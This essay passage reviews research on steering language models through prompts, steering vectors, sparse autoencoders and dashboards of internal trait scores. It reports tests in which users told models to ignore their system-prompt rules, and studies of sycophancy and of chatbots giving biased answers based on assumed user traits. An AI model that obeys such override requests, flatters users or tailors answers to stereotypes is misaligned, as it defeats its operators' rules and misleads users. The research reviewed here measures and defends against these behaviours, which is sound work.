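*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) found something similar in real features. Some features respond to the model's input, others affect its output, and most do only one. The original AxBench test chose features by their labels, which are usually based on inputs. Choosing them by their effect on the output instead nearly tripled the sparse autoencoders' steering score.

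Knowing where a model stores a fact is a poor guide to changing that fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) studied 652 facts that the model GPT-J could complete correctly.

To locate a fact, the researchers used *causal tracing*. Given "The Space Needle is in the city of", GPT-J assigned "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. When they scrambled the numbers for "The Space Needle", the probability fell to 0.001. They then restored the original activations at a few layers at a time and measured how much of the probability came back:

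tracing effect = P(Seattle, with activations restored) − P(Seattle, scrambled)

In tracing, the layers with the largest effect appear to hold the fact. The researchers changed facts with ROME, a method that rewrites weights in one layer's feed-forward step so that the model gives a new, false answer. In most layers, how well an edit worked was almost unrelated to how strongly tracing had linked that layer to the fact. At layer 6, ROME's usual target, the correlation was slightly negative, at −0.13. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in how well edits worked, and adding the tracing results raised that to 94.8%.

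ROME succeeded more than 96% of the time at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation in success for tracing to explain. That makes the result somewhat less damning than it first looks. But the researchers found much the same with other editing methods, models and measures of success, and a model's maker would still learn almost nothing from tracing about which layer to edit. Interpretability can correctly show where information is without showing how to change it.

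### How later methods caught up

The vector trained at a fixed strength came last in AxBench, scoring only 0.072 on the smaller Gemma at layer 10. In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) trained the strength as well as the direction, and much the same kind of vector scored 0.736, slightly above prompting's 0.698. The change to the activations is strength × direction, so the two have to learn at compatible speeds. Bao and colleagues calculated that, for a model whose activations contain n numbers, the learning rate should scale as 1/√n for the direction and √n for the strength. They improved the score by changing how the vector was trained, without learning anything new about what the model's activations meant.

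They also found that adding the vector to only four tokens of the user's request, two at the start and two at the end, worked better than adding it to the whole text.

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, changed the training goal instead. They used preference training, but adjusted one vector rather than the model's weights. They trained it on pairs of replies, one with the concept and one without. Training favoured the reply with the concept when the vector was added to the activations, and the other reply when the vector's direction was removed from them.

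Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, started from the observation that a prompt also steers a model by changing its activations. They ran a model on the same reply with and without an instruction in the prompt and subtracted one set of activations from the other. The instruction changed some tokens a great deal and others hardly at all, whereas an ordinary steering vector pushes every token equally hard. So they trained a control that sets its own strength at each token:

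new activation = old activation + α × max(0, old activation · w + b) × direction

Training chooses w, b and the direction to reproduce the changes that a successful prompt makes. The user can then adjust α to make the effect stronger or weaker. The best version acts on every layer and imitated the prompt very closely. For sycophancy in one small Llama model, it produced activations from layer 10 onwards that were closer to the original prompt's than those produced by rewordings with the same meaning.

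The table compares these methods with prompting on AxBench. Scores are not comparable across rows because the concepts and reply lengths vary.

| Model and source of concepts | Prompt | Preference-trained vector | Vector on four prompt tokens | Imitation of a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 10 | 0.698 | 0.756 | 0.803 | – |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | 0.731 | 0.606 | – | 0.871 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 1.075 | 0.892 | 0.905 | 1.120 |
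| Gemma-3-12B | 1.486 | 1.230 | – | – |
| Gemma-3-27B | 1.547 | 1.269 | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.060 | 0.947 | 1.102 | – |

The preference-trained vector reached about 83% of prompting's score on the models with 9 and 12 billion weights and 82% on the one with 27 billion, so the gap barely changed with model size. The method that imitates a prompt beat prompting on both models tested, though only slightly on the larger one. On the smaller one, its replies were also noticeably less relevant to the request.

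At the same level of coherence as prompting, it also made models express the character traits "evil", "sycophantic" and "hallucinating" more strongly. The difference was slight in two Llama models and clear in a Qwen model, which scored 83.9 out of 100, against 71.6 for prompting. On instructions about format, such as how many sections to write, steering did not consistently beat prompting. Gemma-2-9B followed 71.9% of these instructions with the best steering method, 85.7% with prompting and 93.1% with prompting and steering combined, which suggests that a developer with access to both has little reason to use only one.

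Sparse autoencoders have improved less. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used labelled examples to select and name the features. This brought the autoencoders' AxBench scores close to LoRA's, but LoRA had scored well below prompting.

Heyman and Vandeputte's result is the best evidence here that using a model's internals gives better control, because they improved the method by measuring what happened inside the model. It is also good evidence that specifying an output is useful. They generated training examples with a prompt, used a judge model to keep the replies in which the prompt had worked, and trained the control to reproduce the effect. A control made this way may be more reliable than its prompt, but someone first has to write a prompt that works at least some of the time.

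### Side effects and stubborn users

AxBench measures whether a steered reply is fluent and relevant, but not whether the model can still do difficult work. Bao and colleagues tested this with school arithmetic problems. Qwen2.5-32B solved 97% of them without steering, 93% with a prompt asking for an unrelated concept, 79% with the vector applied to four tokens, and 7% with a preference-trained vector applied throughout the text. Prompting also reduced accuracy the least in both Gemma models.

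This matters for the supportive chatbot, whose users will sometimes ask about medication or debt. A vector that makes replies warmer could also make the chatbot worse at calculating a repayment, and its builder might not notice from reading a few sympathetic replies. Goyal and Daumé argue that researchers have tested thoroughly whether steering works but not whether it changes only what they intended. They propose checking general abilities and fluency, behaviours closely related to the intended one, and whether those behaviours hold up on unfamiliar inputs. For a chatbot steered towards warmth, candour is an obvious related behaviour to check.

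Steering has a clearer advantage over prompting when users try to override the model's rules. Wu, Yu and colleagues took 20 rules of the kind a company might put in a system prompt and had users tell the model to ignore them. With the rules at the start of the prompt, Gemma-3-12B scored 0.427 out of 2 for following them in a fluent, relevant reply. With a preference-trained steering vector, it scored 0.870. For Gemma-3-27B, the scores were 0.275 and 0.734. Prompted rules were less effective in the larger model, probably because it was better at following instructions, including the instruction to disregard earlier ones.

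Without an attack, prompts were still better than vectors at keeping a concept out of a reply. When the attack was a long series of rule-breaking examples, repeating the system prompt after the user's message worked about as well as the vector but risked revealing the prompt's contents.

Bao and colleagues also found that vectors withstood attacks better than prompts. The vectors that acted throughout the text were the hardest to override, but they were also the ones that ruined the model's arithmetic.

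A user who writes "stop worrying and just tell me the restaurant is a brilliant idea" might get past a system prompt that forbids flattery, while a steering vector against flattery might still work. But the vector would let the chatbot's builder control what the user can get, and a user with a good reason to want a different tone would find it just as hard to change. The tests covered concepts and rules, not flattery, so they show only that such a vector is plausible.

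### Goals that words express badly

People who hold the understanding view can reply that these tests favor prompting. Every task in AxBench begins with a description in ordinary language, which is given to both the model that writes the prompts and the judge. In Bhalla and colleagues' main test, the goal is often a single word, and the method succeeds if the word appears. Neither test could include a concept that nobody can describe, yet reading internals should help most with such concepts. Wu, Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they have "not fully explored the unique advantages" of methods with access to internals.

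The reply seems right about what the tests leave out, but it doesn't explain why steering did worse on goals that are easy to put into words. A good steering method should handle coffee and chess too, and the improvement since AxBench shows that poor training was part of the problem. Accepting the reply also means conceding a lot, because most of what people want from a chatbot can be put into words at least roughly.

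A few tests have used harder goals. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) steered replies towards the six levels of Bloom's taxonomy, which teachers use to rank tasks from remembering facts to creating something new. Its method scored highest on five of the six levels, though some margins were small, such as 1.399 against 1.389 for "evaluate". Every method did badly on "remember", which required the model to stop elaborating. These goals are more abstract than yoga, but a prompt can still state them because they have names and textbook definitions.

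Degree is also hard to express in words, but a user can adjust it with Heyman and Vandeputte's α. However, AxBench scores each steering method at its single best strength, so a control that could reach every level in between would not score higher for it.

Pictures and sound contain more that is hard to describe, but the evidence for them is thinner. Huang and colleagues cite work that used sparse autoencoder features to stop an audio model from falsely detecting speech, and to suppress harmful content or edit particular concepts in pictures. They do not say how well a well-written prompt would have done on the same tasks. The slider for eye size is closer to the right kind of test, but making it did not require interpreting any activations.

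None of these comparisons used a goal that people could recognise but struggled to state, although such a test would not be hard to design. The builder of the supportive chatbot could collect pairs of replies in which people agree that one is warmer without being more flattering. One team would get an hour to write the best prompt it could, which could include examples from the pairs. Another would train a steering vector on the same pairs. People who had seen neither the prompt nor any description of the goal would then judge new replies from both. If the vector did better, the builder would also need to compare it with fine-tuning on those pairs, to find out whether the improvement came from acting on the activations or from the examples.

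## Can users get the output they want by describing it?

In AxBench, a language model wrote the prompts from a ready-made description of each concept. Most users have to work out what they want and write their own prompts. The specification view assumes they can do this, or can show an example instead, and that the model will then produce what they asked for. But a user may be unable to put a goal into words, and the model may not follow a well-written prompt.

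### What a model can produce and what a user can reach

If an image model never draws the kitchen someone has in mind, it may be incapable of drawing it, or the user may not have found the right prompt. Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, separate these two kinds of failure. They call everything a model can generate its *producible set*. They also give each user a reward function, which assigns a number to every possible output according to how well it meets that user's goal. The shortfall between the best possible reward and the reward the user gets then has two parts:

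producibility gap = best possible reward − best reward in the producible set

steerability gap = best reward in the producible set − reward the user gets

Suppose the builder of the supportive chatbot scores replies to the user with the restaurant plan on a scale where the ideal reply gets a 10. The best reply the model can produce would get a 9, but the builder's prompt produces a reply that gets only a 5. The producibility gap is 1 and the steerability gap is 4. A model with a wider range could raise the score by one point, but the other four points depend on finding a better way to steer.

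A model that gives everyone the same output has no steerability gap, because nobody could get a better output from it. Vafa and colleagues moved an image model partway toward this extreme by limiting how many random starting points it could use. People then came closer to their target pictures, but the model could match a narrower range of pictures. This trade-off is not inevitable, since DALL-E 3 is more sophisticated than DALL-E 2 and people steered it at least as well.

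### Reproducing a picture

Researchers rarely know exactly what a user wants or which of the model's possible outputs would be best. Vafa and colleagues avoid this problem by showing a person an output from the model and asking them to make the same model reproduce it. The model can produce the target, so the producibility gap is zero, and any difference between the target and the user's result is the steerability gap.

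In one study, 277 participants wrote prompts to reproduce 554 target images, using ten image models that included DALL-E 3 and several versions of Stable Diffusion. Each target came from a caption that the participants never saw. They had five attempts at each target and saw the result of each prompt before writing the next. Other people judged the results and said they would be unsatisfied with 60% of the pictures as substitutes for the target and very satisfied with only 10%.

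Practice helped little. Users' fifth picture was closer to the target than their first only 62% of the time, when chance alone would give 50%. Their best attempts were clearly better than their first, but some of that improvement may have been luck, since they tried several prompts. To estimate the effect of luck, the researchers had a language model write more detailed variations of users' first prompts without seeing the target or the pictures those prompts had produced. Its best variations achieved 52% of the users' improvement when it had as many tries as they did, and 87% when it had twenty.

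The models also contributed to the problem. In at least some cases, users described the target well enough but the model drew something else. The researchers asked people whether each prompt better described the target or the picture that the model had made from it. If the models followed prompts well, people should have chosen the model's picture at least half the time. Instead, they chose the target 54% of the time for first prompts and 62% for fifth prompts.

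The results for text were no better. Participants saw a news headline and a restyled version, and had to get a language model to turn the first into the second without using the second headline's words. Across five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, judges were very satisfied with fewer than a fifth of the results. The last attempt was closer to the restyled headline than the first attempt 47% of the time, no better than chance.

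The test is stricter than ordinary use. Someone who needs clip art for a talk would accept many different pictures, and the test bans the target's words, which most people would try first. The models are also fairly old. Newer image models accept a picture as part of the request, so a user who had the target could upload it, but that would not help someone who has only an idea of a picture.

### Choosing pictures instead of rewriting prompts

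Vafa and colleagues also built a steering aid that asks users to choose between pictures. The user types one prompt, and the system then offers two variations on the resulting picture. The user picks one or keeps the current picture, and the system offers two more. It makes each variation by adding random amounts to the numbers from which the model builds the picture, namely the starting noise and the embedding of the prompt:

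new picture = model(current numbers + random change)

Large changes are useful early on, and small ones are more useful when the picture is nearly right. The researchers used *reinforcement learning* (training by trial and reward) to set the size of the changes based on the number of attempts so far and whether the user had accepted the last suggestion. Simulated users, who always chose the picture most similar to a known target, provided the training data.

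Five hundred people then tested the aid on Stable Diffusion 1.4, an older model that the researchers could run themselves. The table shows how much similarity to the target, as measured by software, increased from the first picture to the last, and how often the last picture was closer than the first.

| Method | Gain, varied pictures | Last picture closer | Gain, tile patterns | Last picture closer |
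|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the prompt | 0.025 | 55% | 0.029 | 56% |
| Choosing between random variations | 0.040 | 62% | 0.053 | 67% |
| Choosing between variations of learned size | 0.053 | 74% | 0.072 | 71% |

The learned aid produced more than twice the gain that rewriting prompts did. This comparison may overstate the aid's advantage, because the researchers used the same similarity measure to train the aid and to score it. But random variations, which involved no such training, also beat rewriting.

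These results are evidence against prompting, which is how most people specify what they want, but not against specification in general, because users of the aid still showed the system what they wanted by choosing pictures, and the aid's settings came from data. The researchers needed access to the model's internal numbers, but not knowledge of what any of them meant. In her thesis, *The Steerability of Generative Models*, Bentley (2025) treats this as a general method, in which developers train tools that help people "articulate and achieve their goals".

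### Dials that people can understand

The aid's random changes had no names, so users could not ask for a particular one. An older study, *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction* (Ross, Chen and colleagues, 2021), suggests that people steer much better when they can tell what each control does. Its participants also tried to reproduce a model's output, but by moving sliders instead of writing prompts. Each slider set one of the numbers that a small model used to generate its picture.

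In one version, the pictures were simple shapes and the five sliders controlled shape, rotation, size, horizontal position and vertical position. In another, the sliders belonged to an *autoencoder*, a network that had learned to compress each picture into five numbers and rebuild it. Moving one of its sliders usually changed several things at once. Participants had to match the target closely and could skip it after thirty seconds. They matched 75% of the targets with the intelligible sliders and 15% with the autoencoder's. When the pictures were wavy lines, they matched 83% and 34%.

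Handwritten digits have no obvious set of sliders, so the researchers used digit labels to train a model with a separate control for which digit appears. People matched 73% of the targets with this model and 38% with a plain autoencoder. When both models had ten controls instead of five, the figures were 71% and 35%.

In smaller sessions, the researchers asked participants to think aloud. When people understood the sliders, they set them one after another and knew which way to move each. Otherwise, they nudged sliders and watched whether the match score went up. One participant found this easy enough to hold a conversation at the same time.

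The digit models also show why it helps to measure steerability separately from what a model can produce. The plain autoencoder rebuilt unfamiliar digits more accurately than the model trained with labels, so it could produce a better range of pictures, but people were worse at getting the one they wanted. The labelled model's narrower range can't fully explain this, even if a narrower range makes models easier to search, because people also did worse with a third model that rebuilt digits even less accurately than the labelled one.

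Ross and colleagues also tested whether people could read a slider's setting from a picture, with sample pictures to help them. For the wavy lines, participants were right 81% of the time with the autoencoder and 65% with the intelligible sliders. They could often answer by matching pictures, without working out what the slider did. A test of how well people read a control may therefore be a poor measure of how well they can use it.

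This is good evidence that understandable controls help, but it supports only a modest form of the understanding view. Participants needed to know what each slider did, as Norman did with his second refrigerator, but not how the network turned the setting into a picture. The models were also tiny. Ross and colleagues warn that people may be unable to cope with a hundred sliders, and a modern image model computes far more numbers than that.

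### Conversation as a control problem

*GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) treats a conversation with a generative model as a control system, with the user's prompts as the controls. The paper measures some property of each output, such as how formal a story is on a scale from 0 to 1. A value is *reachable* from a given opening if some sequence of prompts produces it within a fixed number of turns. A model is *controllable* over a range of values if every value in that range is reachable from every opening, or in practice from nearly every one.

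Nobody can try every prompt, so the researchers try a random sample and calculate how many tries they need. Suppose they divide the formality scale into ten bands and care about any band that turns up in at least 5% of tries. The chance that m tries all miss one such band is at most 0.95ᵐ. With ten bands:

chance of missing any of them ≤ 10 × 0.95ᵐ

After 104 tries, the researchers can be 95% confident that they have seen every band that turns up at least one time in twenty. They repeat the process from many openings and keep only the bands that the model reached from every opening. The calculation works for any model because it doesn't depend on the model's internals.

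The guarantee covers only the kinds of prompts and openings in the sample, so unusual wording might still produce a band that never appeared. Cheng and colleagues checked by hand that some prompt could produce stories at the formality levels they requested, including the two extremes. The failures they found are therefore closer to steerability gaps than to producibility gaps.

Those failures were common. Researchers asked three language models, each with three or four billion parameters, to write at a certain level of formality, then told them what level they had reached and whether it was too high or too low. Without examples in the prompt, none was fully controllable within five turns. With five examples, two were, but one of these often missed the particular level requested. The models also tended to overshoot when corrected, so a story that was too formal might be followed by one that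 was too casual.

Larger models did better, but a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model given no examples still missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for choosing levels at random. Some tasks were much easier, and one of the small models was almost perfect at producing odd or even numbers on request.

Image models were poor at following instructions most people would consider simple. When researchers asked for between 0 and 20 objects on a white background, the best model was typically off by about 3.5 objects. They had less control over an object's position and none over the strength of a picture's colours.

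These language models are far smaller than the leading commercial ones, which may do much better. The method is more useful than the particular scores, since a developer could apply it to any model through its ordinary interface. But it doesn't show why a model fails, so a developer who found that the prompts tried could not bring a chatbot to a certain level of warmth might still need to examine the model's internals.

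### The case against the prompt box

Agrawala objects that people cannot predict what a prompt will produce. He told Stanford (2026) that image models are "terrible collaborators" because someone who asks for a suburban single-family home may get a modern duplex. Like Hewitt and colleagues, he thinks people and models need a shared set of concepts. His group's remedies, however, mostly give users something outside the network to work with. One, ControlNet, accepts a sketch or a pose. Another turns a description of a 3D scene into code that the user can read and edit before the program draws the scene.

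*Prompting Considered Harmful*, published in Communications of the ACM, argues that developers should phase out prompting as quickly as possible. Prompting looks like ordinary conversation but lacks much of what makes conversation work. A person can ask what someone means and will usually ignore a misspelling or a change of synonym, whereas a model may give a very different answer after such a small change. Some companies rewrite users' prompts behind the scenes, which suggests that they don't expect people to write good ones.

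The writer also worries that if a research team tries hundreds of prompts and reports only the one that worked, other people cannot tell how reliable the result is. This also affects comparisons between prompting and steering vectors, since which method does better may depend on how long the researchers spent looking for a good prompt.

These criticisms of the text box are strong, but they give little support to the idea that users need access to a model's internals. The opinion piece's alternatives include menus, sketching and systems that ask about people's preferences, and designers can add all of these without interpreting the model's activations.

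### Asking users what they mean

*Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* (Wen, Hegemann and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that asks users questions about the image they want. If a user types "an app icon for hiking", the system might ask what the main element should be and show sample pictures of a mountain, a boot, a backpack and a trail. After several such questions, it writes a detailed prompt for the image model.

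To choose a question, the system has a language model guess how likely each answer is, then calculates:

value of question = importance × (−Σ p log p)

The sum is largest when the system is least sure of the answer. If the four main elements are equally likely, the sum is 1.39. If the system gives a plain background a 90% probability and a patterned one 10%, the sum is only 0.33. When both features matter equally, the system asks about the main element first.

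In a study with 128 people, those who answered questions rated the match between the pictures and their intentions 19.8% higher than those who wrote their own prompts. They reported no significant difference in workload, although they found only about half the questions useful. In separate tests with simulated users, automatically rewriting the first prompt without asking questions helped little, because the rewrite could not add information that only the user had.

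The ratings are not quite comparable with the reproduction test, because people chose their own goals and the questions may have changed those goals. One participant wrote that the system "helped me tease out details I had not thought of". That is useful, but people whose goals have shifted towards the options on the screen may rate the result more generously. Vafa and colleagues avoided this problem by fixing the target in advance.

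Some requirements suit a menu better than a written description. *We Need Structured Output* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 51 professionals at a large technology company with experience writing prompts. They generally preferred buttons and menus for exact requirements, such as a list with a fixed number of items, and ordinary language for vague ones, such as a cheerful tone. The researchers built a tool that lets users pick a format from a menu. As the model writes, the tool allows only tokens that fit the format, so the output always complies. The builder of the supportive chatbot could use it to guarantee a short list of suggestions, but not to guarantee warmth, because there is no simple rule for which tokens are warm.

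Questions and menus are also less helpful when a user wants more or less of something. *HyperTransport* (2026) tested a method that applies a style to a picture by changing an image model's activations, with a strength that the user sets between 0 and 1. The rank correlation between this setting and the strength of the style in the picture was 0.98 in one model and 0.89 in another, where 1 means that the order matched perfectly. Prompts that asked for more or less of the style reached at most 0.37, and most of their effect came from naming the style at all.

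This is a real advantage for methods that act on internals, though the sliders that researchers train on examples can also offer intermediate settings.

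## Do people steer better when they can see a model's internal state?

People who adjust a prompt or a slider usually judge the effect by the output. Viégas and Wattenberg, who proposed dashboards for chatbots, think people would steer better if they could also see some of the model's internal state. Researchers can test this by showing this state to some people and not to others.

A display could help people *predict* what a model will do or *steer* it towards what they want, and people can do one without the other. The builder of the supportive chatbot might learn from a display that a prompt will lead to flattery, but still not know how to write one that doesn't. Another builder might move a slider until the replies sound right without knowing in advance what any setting will do. So far, displays have improved prediction by one debatable measure and have not changed how people write prompts.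 Sliders have helped people more, but it is unclear how much of the benefit comes from the model's internals.

### A chatbot's picture of its user

TalkTuner, a dashboard from Viégas and Wattenberg's laboratory, shows a chatbot's assumptions about its user's age, gender, education and social class, and lets the user change them. The researchers built it in 2024 on LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open model now several generations old, and describe it in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*. They found no suitable collection of conversations labelled with these user traits, so they had language models write 13,900 conversations with users of known types, such as a user over 64.

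The researchers trained two sets of probes on these conversations. For the *reading* probes, they added an unfinished sentence after the user's last message, such as "I think the age of this user is", and used the activations at its final token. For the *control* probes, they used the activations at the end of the user's message, where the model is about to answer the request. Each probe's direction also works as a steering vector.

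To test the vectors, the researchers asked the model 30 questions for each attribute, including how to style one's hair for a formal event. The model answered each question twice, for instance once with its activations pushed towards "female" and once towards "male". GPT-4 then had to identify which answer was which, so guessing would succeed half the time.

| Probe and test | Age | Gender | Education | Social class |
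|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading probe, accuracy in reading | 98% | 94% | 96% | 97% |
| Control probe, accuracy in reading | 96% | 91% | 93% | 95% |
| Reading probe, success in changing replies | 90% | 80% | 87% | 93% |
| Control probe, success in changing replies | 100% | 93% | 100% | 97% |

For all four attributes, the probe that was slightly better at reading the attribute was worse at changing the model's replies. TalkTuner shows users a single bar for each attribute, but it uses different directions to read the attribute and to control it.

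Changing the chatbot's assumptions about a user could have surprising effects. When someone asked about travelling to Hawaii, the chatbot first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers made it assume the user's social class was low, it said there were no direct flights. A user who saw only the second answer would have no reason to suspect that this assumption had affected it.

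Nineteen people then tried TalkTuner. Sixteen were students or researchers, and most had a background in science or technology. They asked for help with a party outfit, a trip and an exercise plan, using a plain chatbot, one with the display, and one with both the display and the controls. After six turns, the display was right about their age, gender and education 78% of the time on average. Over all turns, it was right more often for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%).

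These figures are well below the probes' accuracy on invented conversations. *Inside the Black Box* (Weaver, 2025) describes a workshop at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center where some participants worried that such probes reflect stereotypes. The workshop's proposals included using real conversations as well as invented ones.

The display could be informative even when it was wrong about the user. One man found that it classed him as female while the chatbot was recommending dresses. The display accurately showed the assumption behind the chatbot's advice.

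Nearly half the participants found biased replies, many by experimenting with the settings. One asked for a ten-day Maldives itinerary and got only eight days after setting his social class to low. Three got more detailed answers after setting their gender to male. One woman was sad to find that "the settings to get a better answer didn't actually match my profile". Even so, participants strongly wanted to see the readings (6.11 out of 7) and use the controls (6.00). Five volunteered that they preferred the controls to writing prompts.

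The study is good evidence that the controls change replies and that people can use them to find hidden bias. People could find the same bias by telling an ordinary chatbot that they are rich or poor, but they would first have to think to try it. The study does not show that anyone steered better, because the researchers did not measure whether participants got a more suitable outfit or itinerary than they could have by typing a sentence about themselves.

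### Designing a supportive chatbot

Karny and colleagues tested their 2025 display, Neural Transparency, on almost the same task as the one facing the builder of the supportive chatbot. They asked 80 people to write a system prompt for a chatbot that would offer emotional support through difficult times. Everyone first predicted how strongly the chatbot would show various traits. Then 42 people saw trait scores computed from their prompt, while the other 38 saw only a list of definitions. Everyone could chat with their chatbot for ten minutes and rewrite the prompt.

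People's predictions tended to rise and fall with the scores, with a correlation of 0.68 for empathy. But on average they were too high or too low for 11 of the 15 traits the researchers could analyse. People expected their chatbots to be more empathetic, encouraging and honest, and less sycophantic, than the scores indicated. If the scores are right, people who ask for support commonly get more flattery than they expect.

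But the scores may be inaccurate. Karny and colleagues checked them against prompts a language model had written to express each trait at five levels. The levels explained between 73% and 90% of the variation in the scores for five traits, including empathy, but only about 56% for sycophancy and encouragement and 34% for hallucination. Several of the larger errors, such as overestimates of honesty and factual accuracy, involve the scores for these last three traits.

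The scale is also somewhat arbitrary. The researchers set its top at the highest score produced by prompts written to express the trait as strongly as possible. Participants rated each trait from 0 at one extreme to 10 at its opposite. An 8 for empathy is 60% of the way from the midpoint to 10, so the researchers counted it as 60% of that maximum, but the participant might have meant only "very empathetic".

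The display made no measurable difference to what people built. The finished chatbots had similar trait scores with and without it, and people wrote an average of 1.64 versions of their prompt with it and 1.58 without it. People who saw the display were no more confident about predicting unintended behaviour and no more satisfied with their chatbot's character, but they rated the display's helpfulness at 5.98 out of 7.

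They also reported more trust in their chatbots, at 5.60 out of 7 compared with 5.13 in the other group. But trust was the only one of ten questionnaire comparisons to reach statistical significance (p = 0.042). If the display had no effect on any of ten independent measures, there would still be about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of at least one significant result at the 0.05 level. The increase in trust from before the chat to after it also did not differ between the groups.

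If a display does make people trust a chatbot more, without helping them predict or improve it, it could also make them less careful. But Karny and colleagues argue that transparency can support informed consent even when it does not give people control.

Of the three main studies of displays, this one comes closest to testing steering, because it measured whether people changed their prompts and whether the resulting chatbots differed. It found no effect, though with eighty participants it could easily have missed a small one. Karny and colleagues suggest that the task may have been too easy, since most sensible prompts would produce an acceptable support chatbot, and that people may need more than one session to learn to use the display.

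The display also showed people the chatbot's traits without letting them adjust those traits directly. One participant asked for honesty, saw on the display that it had little weight, and then the chatbot said something false. The warning was useful, but the participant could only respond by rewriting the prompt, which might not work. Another participant complained that it was "hard to do small tweaks". The researchers suggest that future displays let users adjust the traits directly.

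### Following a conversation turn by turn

A chatbot's behaviour can change during a conversation, so a display based only on its system prompt may go out of date. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, tested a display that updates after every message. They used a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and six traits: empathy, toxicity, sycophancy, romanticness, sophistication and roboticness. They found the direction for each trait by subtracting averages, as before, and calculated:

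trait score = (activation · direction) / (direction · direction)

The numerator is the simpler trait score described earlier, which was −2.5 in the toy example with the direction (1, 0, −2). The denominator is the direction multiplied by itself in the same way, which gives 5, so the new score is −0.5. The researchers then divided each score by the absolute value of the most extreme score the trait had reached on the same side of zero in simulated conversations. If this trait's lowest score was −1.25, the final score is −0.5 / 1.25 = −0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1.

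The activation comes from the last token of the user's message, so the program can calculate the score before the model starts its reply. The score is a forecast of the reply and does not change if the reply turns out differently.

The study's 246 participants each had two ten-minute chats, the first without a display. For the second, the researchers randomly assigned 81 people to have no display, 85 to see a fixed display based on the system prompt, and 80 to see the live one. The live display also charted the history of a selected trait and drew attention to the biggest change after each message.

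Participants rated the chatbot on all six traits before and after each chat. The main measure compared their final ratings, converted to the same scale from −1 to 1, with the average score over the whole conversation:

error = √(average over the six traits of (rating − average score)²)

People who saw either display had smaller errors than people who saw none (d = −0.36, the difference between the group averages divided by the typical spread within the groups). If the errors follow a bell curve, the average person with a display had a smaller error than about 64% of people without one. People who saw the live display had smaller errors than people who saw the fixed one, by a similar amount (d = −0.32). That advantage was not statistically significant when the researchers compared people's ratings with the chatbot's starting or final scores instead.

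The displays mainly helped people who talked to a chatbot with a bold, opinionated role-playing persona. In simulations, this chatbot's scores also changed slightly more from message to message than an ordinary assistant's.

People without a display became more confident that they could predict the chatbot, by 0.41 points on a seven-point scale, although their accuracy had not improved. This increase was barely statistically significant (p = 0.046), and the groups with displays showed no such increase. If the result holds up, avoiding this unwarranted confidence may matter more to users than a small gain in accuracy, because people who know they can't predict a chatbot have a reason to check what it tells them.

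None of this measured steering, because participants had no particular behaviour to aim for. The researchers asked them to notice how the chatbot's personality changed and to form a mental model of it.

### Grading people against the display

The main result has a serious problem because the researchers graded people's answers against the same trait scores that the displays showed them, rather than against the chatbot's actual behavior. Someone could get almost every answer right by averaging the live readings, without reading any of the chatbot's replies.

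Karny and colleagues reply that participants had to judge the whole conversation, so they had to combine what they saw over many turns rather than rely on a single reading. That is true, but a person can remember a rough average without understanding how the model behaves. The live display also kept each trait's earlier scores, and participants may have been able to consult it while giving their final ratings, because the rating form appeared in the chat interface.

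A display could also reduce errors just by showing people how large the scores usually are. Suppose each of the six traits has an average score of 0.3 or −0.3. A participant without a display gets every direction right but rates each trait 0.9 or −0.9. Their error is 0.6, which is close to the average error in the first chat. Someone who sees several readings near 0.3 can learn to avoid the ends of the scale without learning anything about the chatbot.

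The first chat gives another reason for doubt. People's average error compared with the ordinary assistant's starting scores was 0.57 when they had read only its system prompt, and 0.63 after they had talked to it for ten minutes. For the role-playing chatbot, the error rose from 0.63 to 0.71. Karny and colleagues conclude that a model's outputs don't give people an accurate idea of its underlying behaviour. But watching a chatbot for ten minutes would normally make people better at judging its behaviour, so perhaps the scores measure something else.

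Before the study, the researchers tested the scores on system prompts that another model had written to express each trait at levels from 1 to 10. For every trait, the scores followed these levels closely (R² of at least 0.90). Three people, one of them an author, also rated 60 of the prompts, and their ratings differed from the intended level by about one point on average. These checks show that the scores reflect what a system prompt asks for, but not that they reflect how a conversation reads, because the three people rated prompts and not replies.

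The scores also responded unevenly to what users wrote. In simulated conversations with the ordinary assistant, messages designed to bring out empathy raised its empathy score by 0.66, while messages designed to bring out sycophancy raised its sycophancy score by only 0.06. The builder of the supportive chatbot would need to know whether the model resisted flattering users or the score failed to detect the flattery.

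### Kind replies and a negative empathy score

One participant, P224, shows why it matters what the scores measure. P224 had the live display and asked the role-playing chatbot for advice on making friends and breaking into audiobook narration. P224 looked at the display but preferred to judge the replies by reading them, described the chatbot as "very kind and empathetic" and gave it the highest possible empathy rating. The chatbot's empathy score was negative on every turn and averaged −0.38, so by the study's measure P224 was among the least accurate participants.

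Karny and colleagues prefer the score because a reply's wording can hide what produced it. For example, a model might fit its answer to a user's bias rather than the facts, with no sign of this in the text. This is a good argument where sycophancy is concerned, because the user with the restaurant plan cannot tell from one compliment whether the chatbot would have praised any plan.

The argument is much weaker for empathy. If a reply acknowledges that someone is lonely and responds kindly, it is hard to see what would make it unempathetic. P224 had also read the replies, whereas each score was a forecast calculated before the reply existed, so where the two disagree, the score is probably the wrong one.

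The score would deserve more weight if it had predicted something P224 couldn't see, such as colder replies later on or worse advice. The researchers report no such prediction. They also didn't ask independent readers to rate the conversation, which could have shown whether P224 was a generous judge. They themselves write that the replies "read as supportive on the surface".

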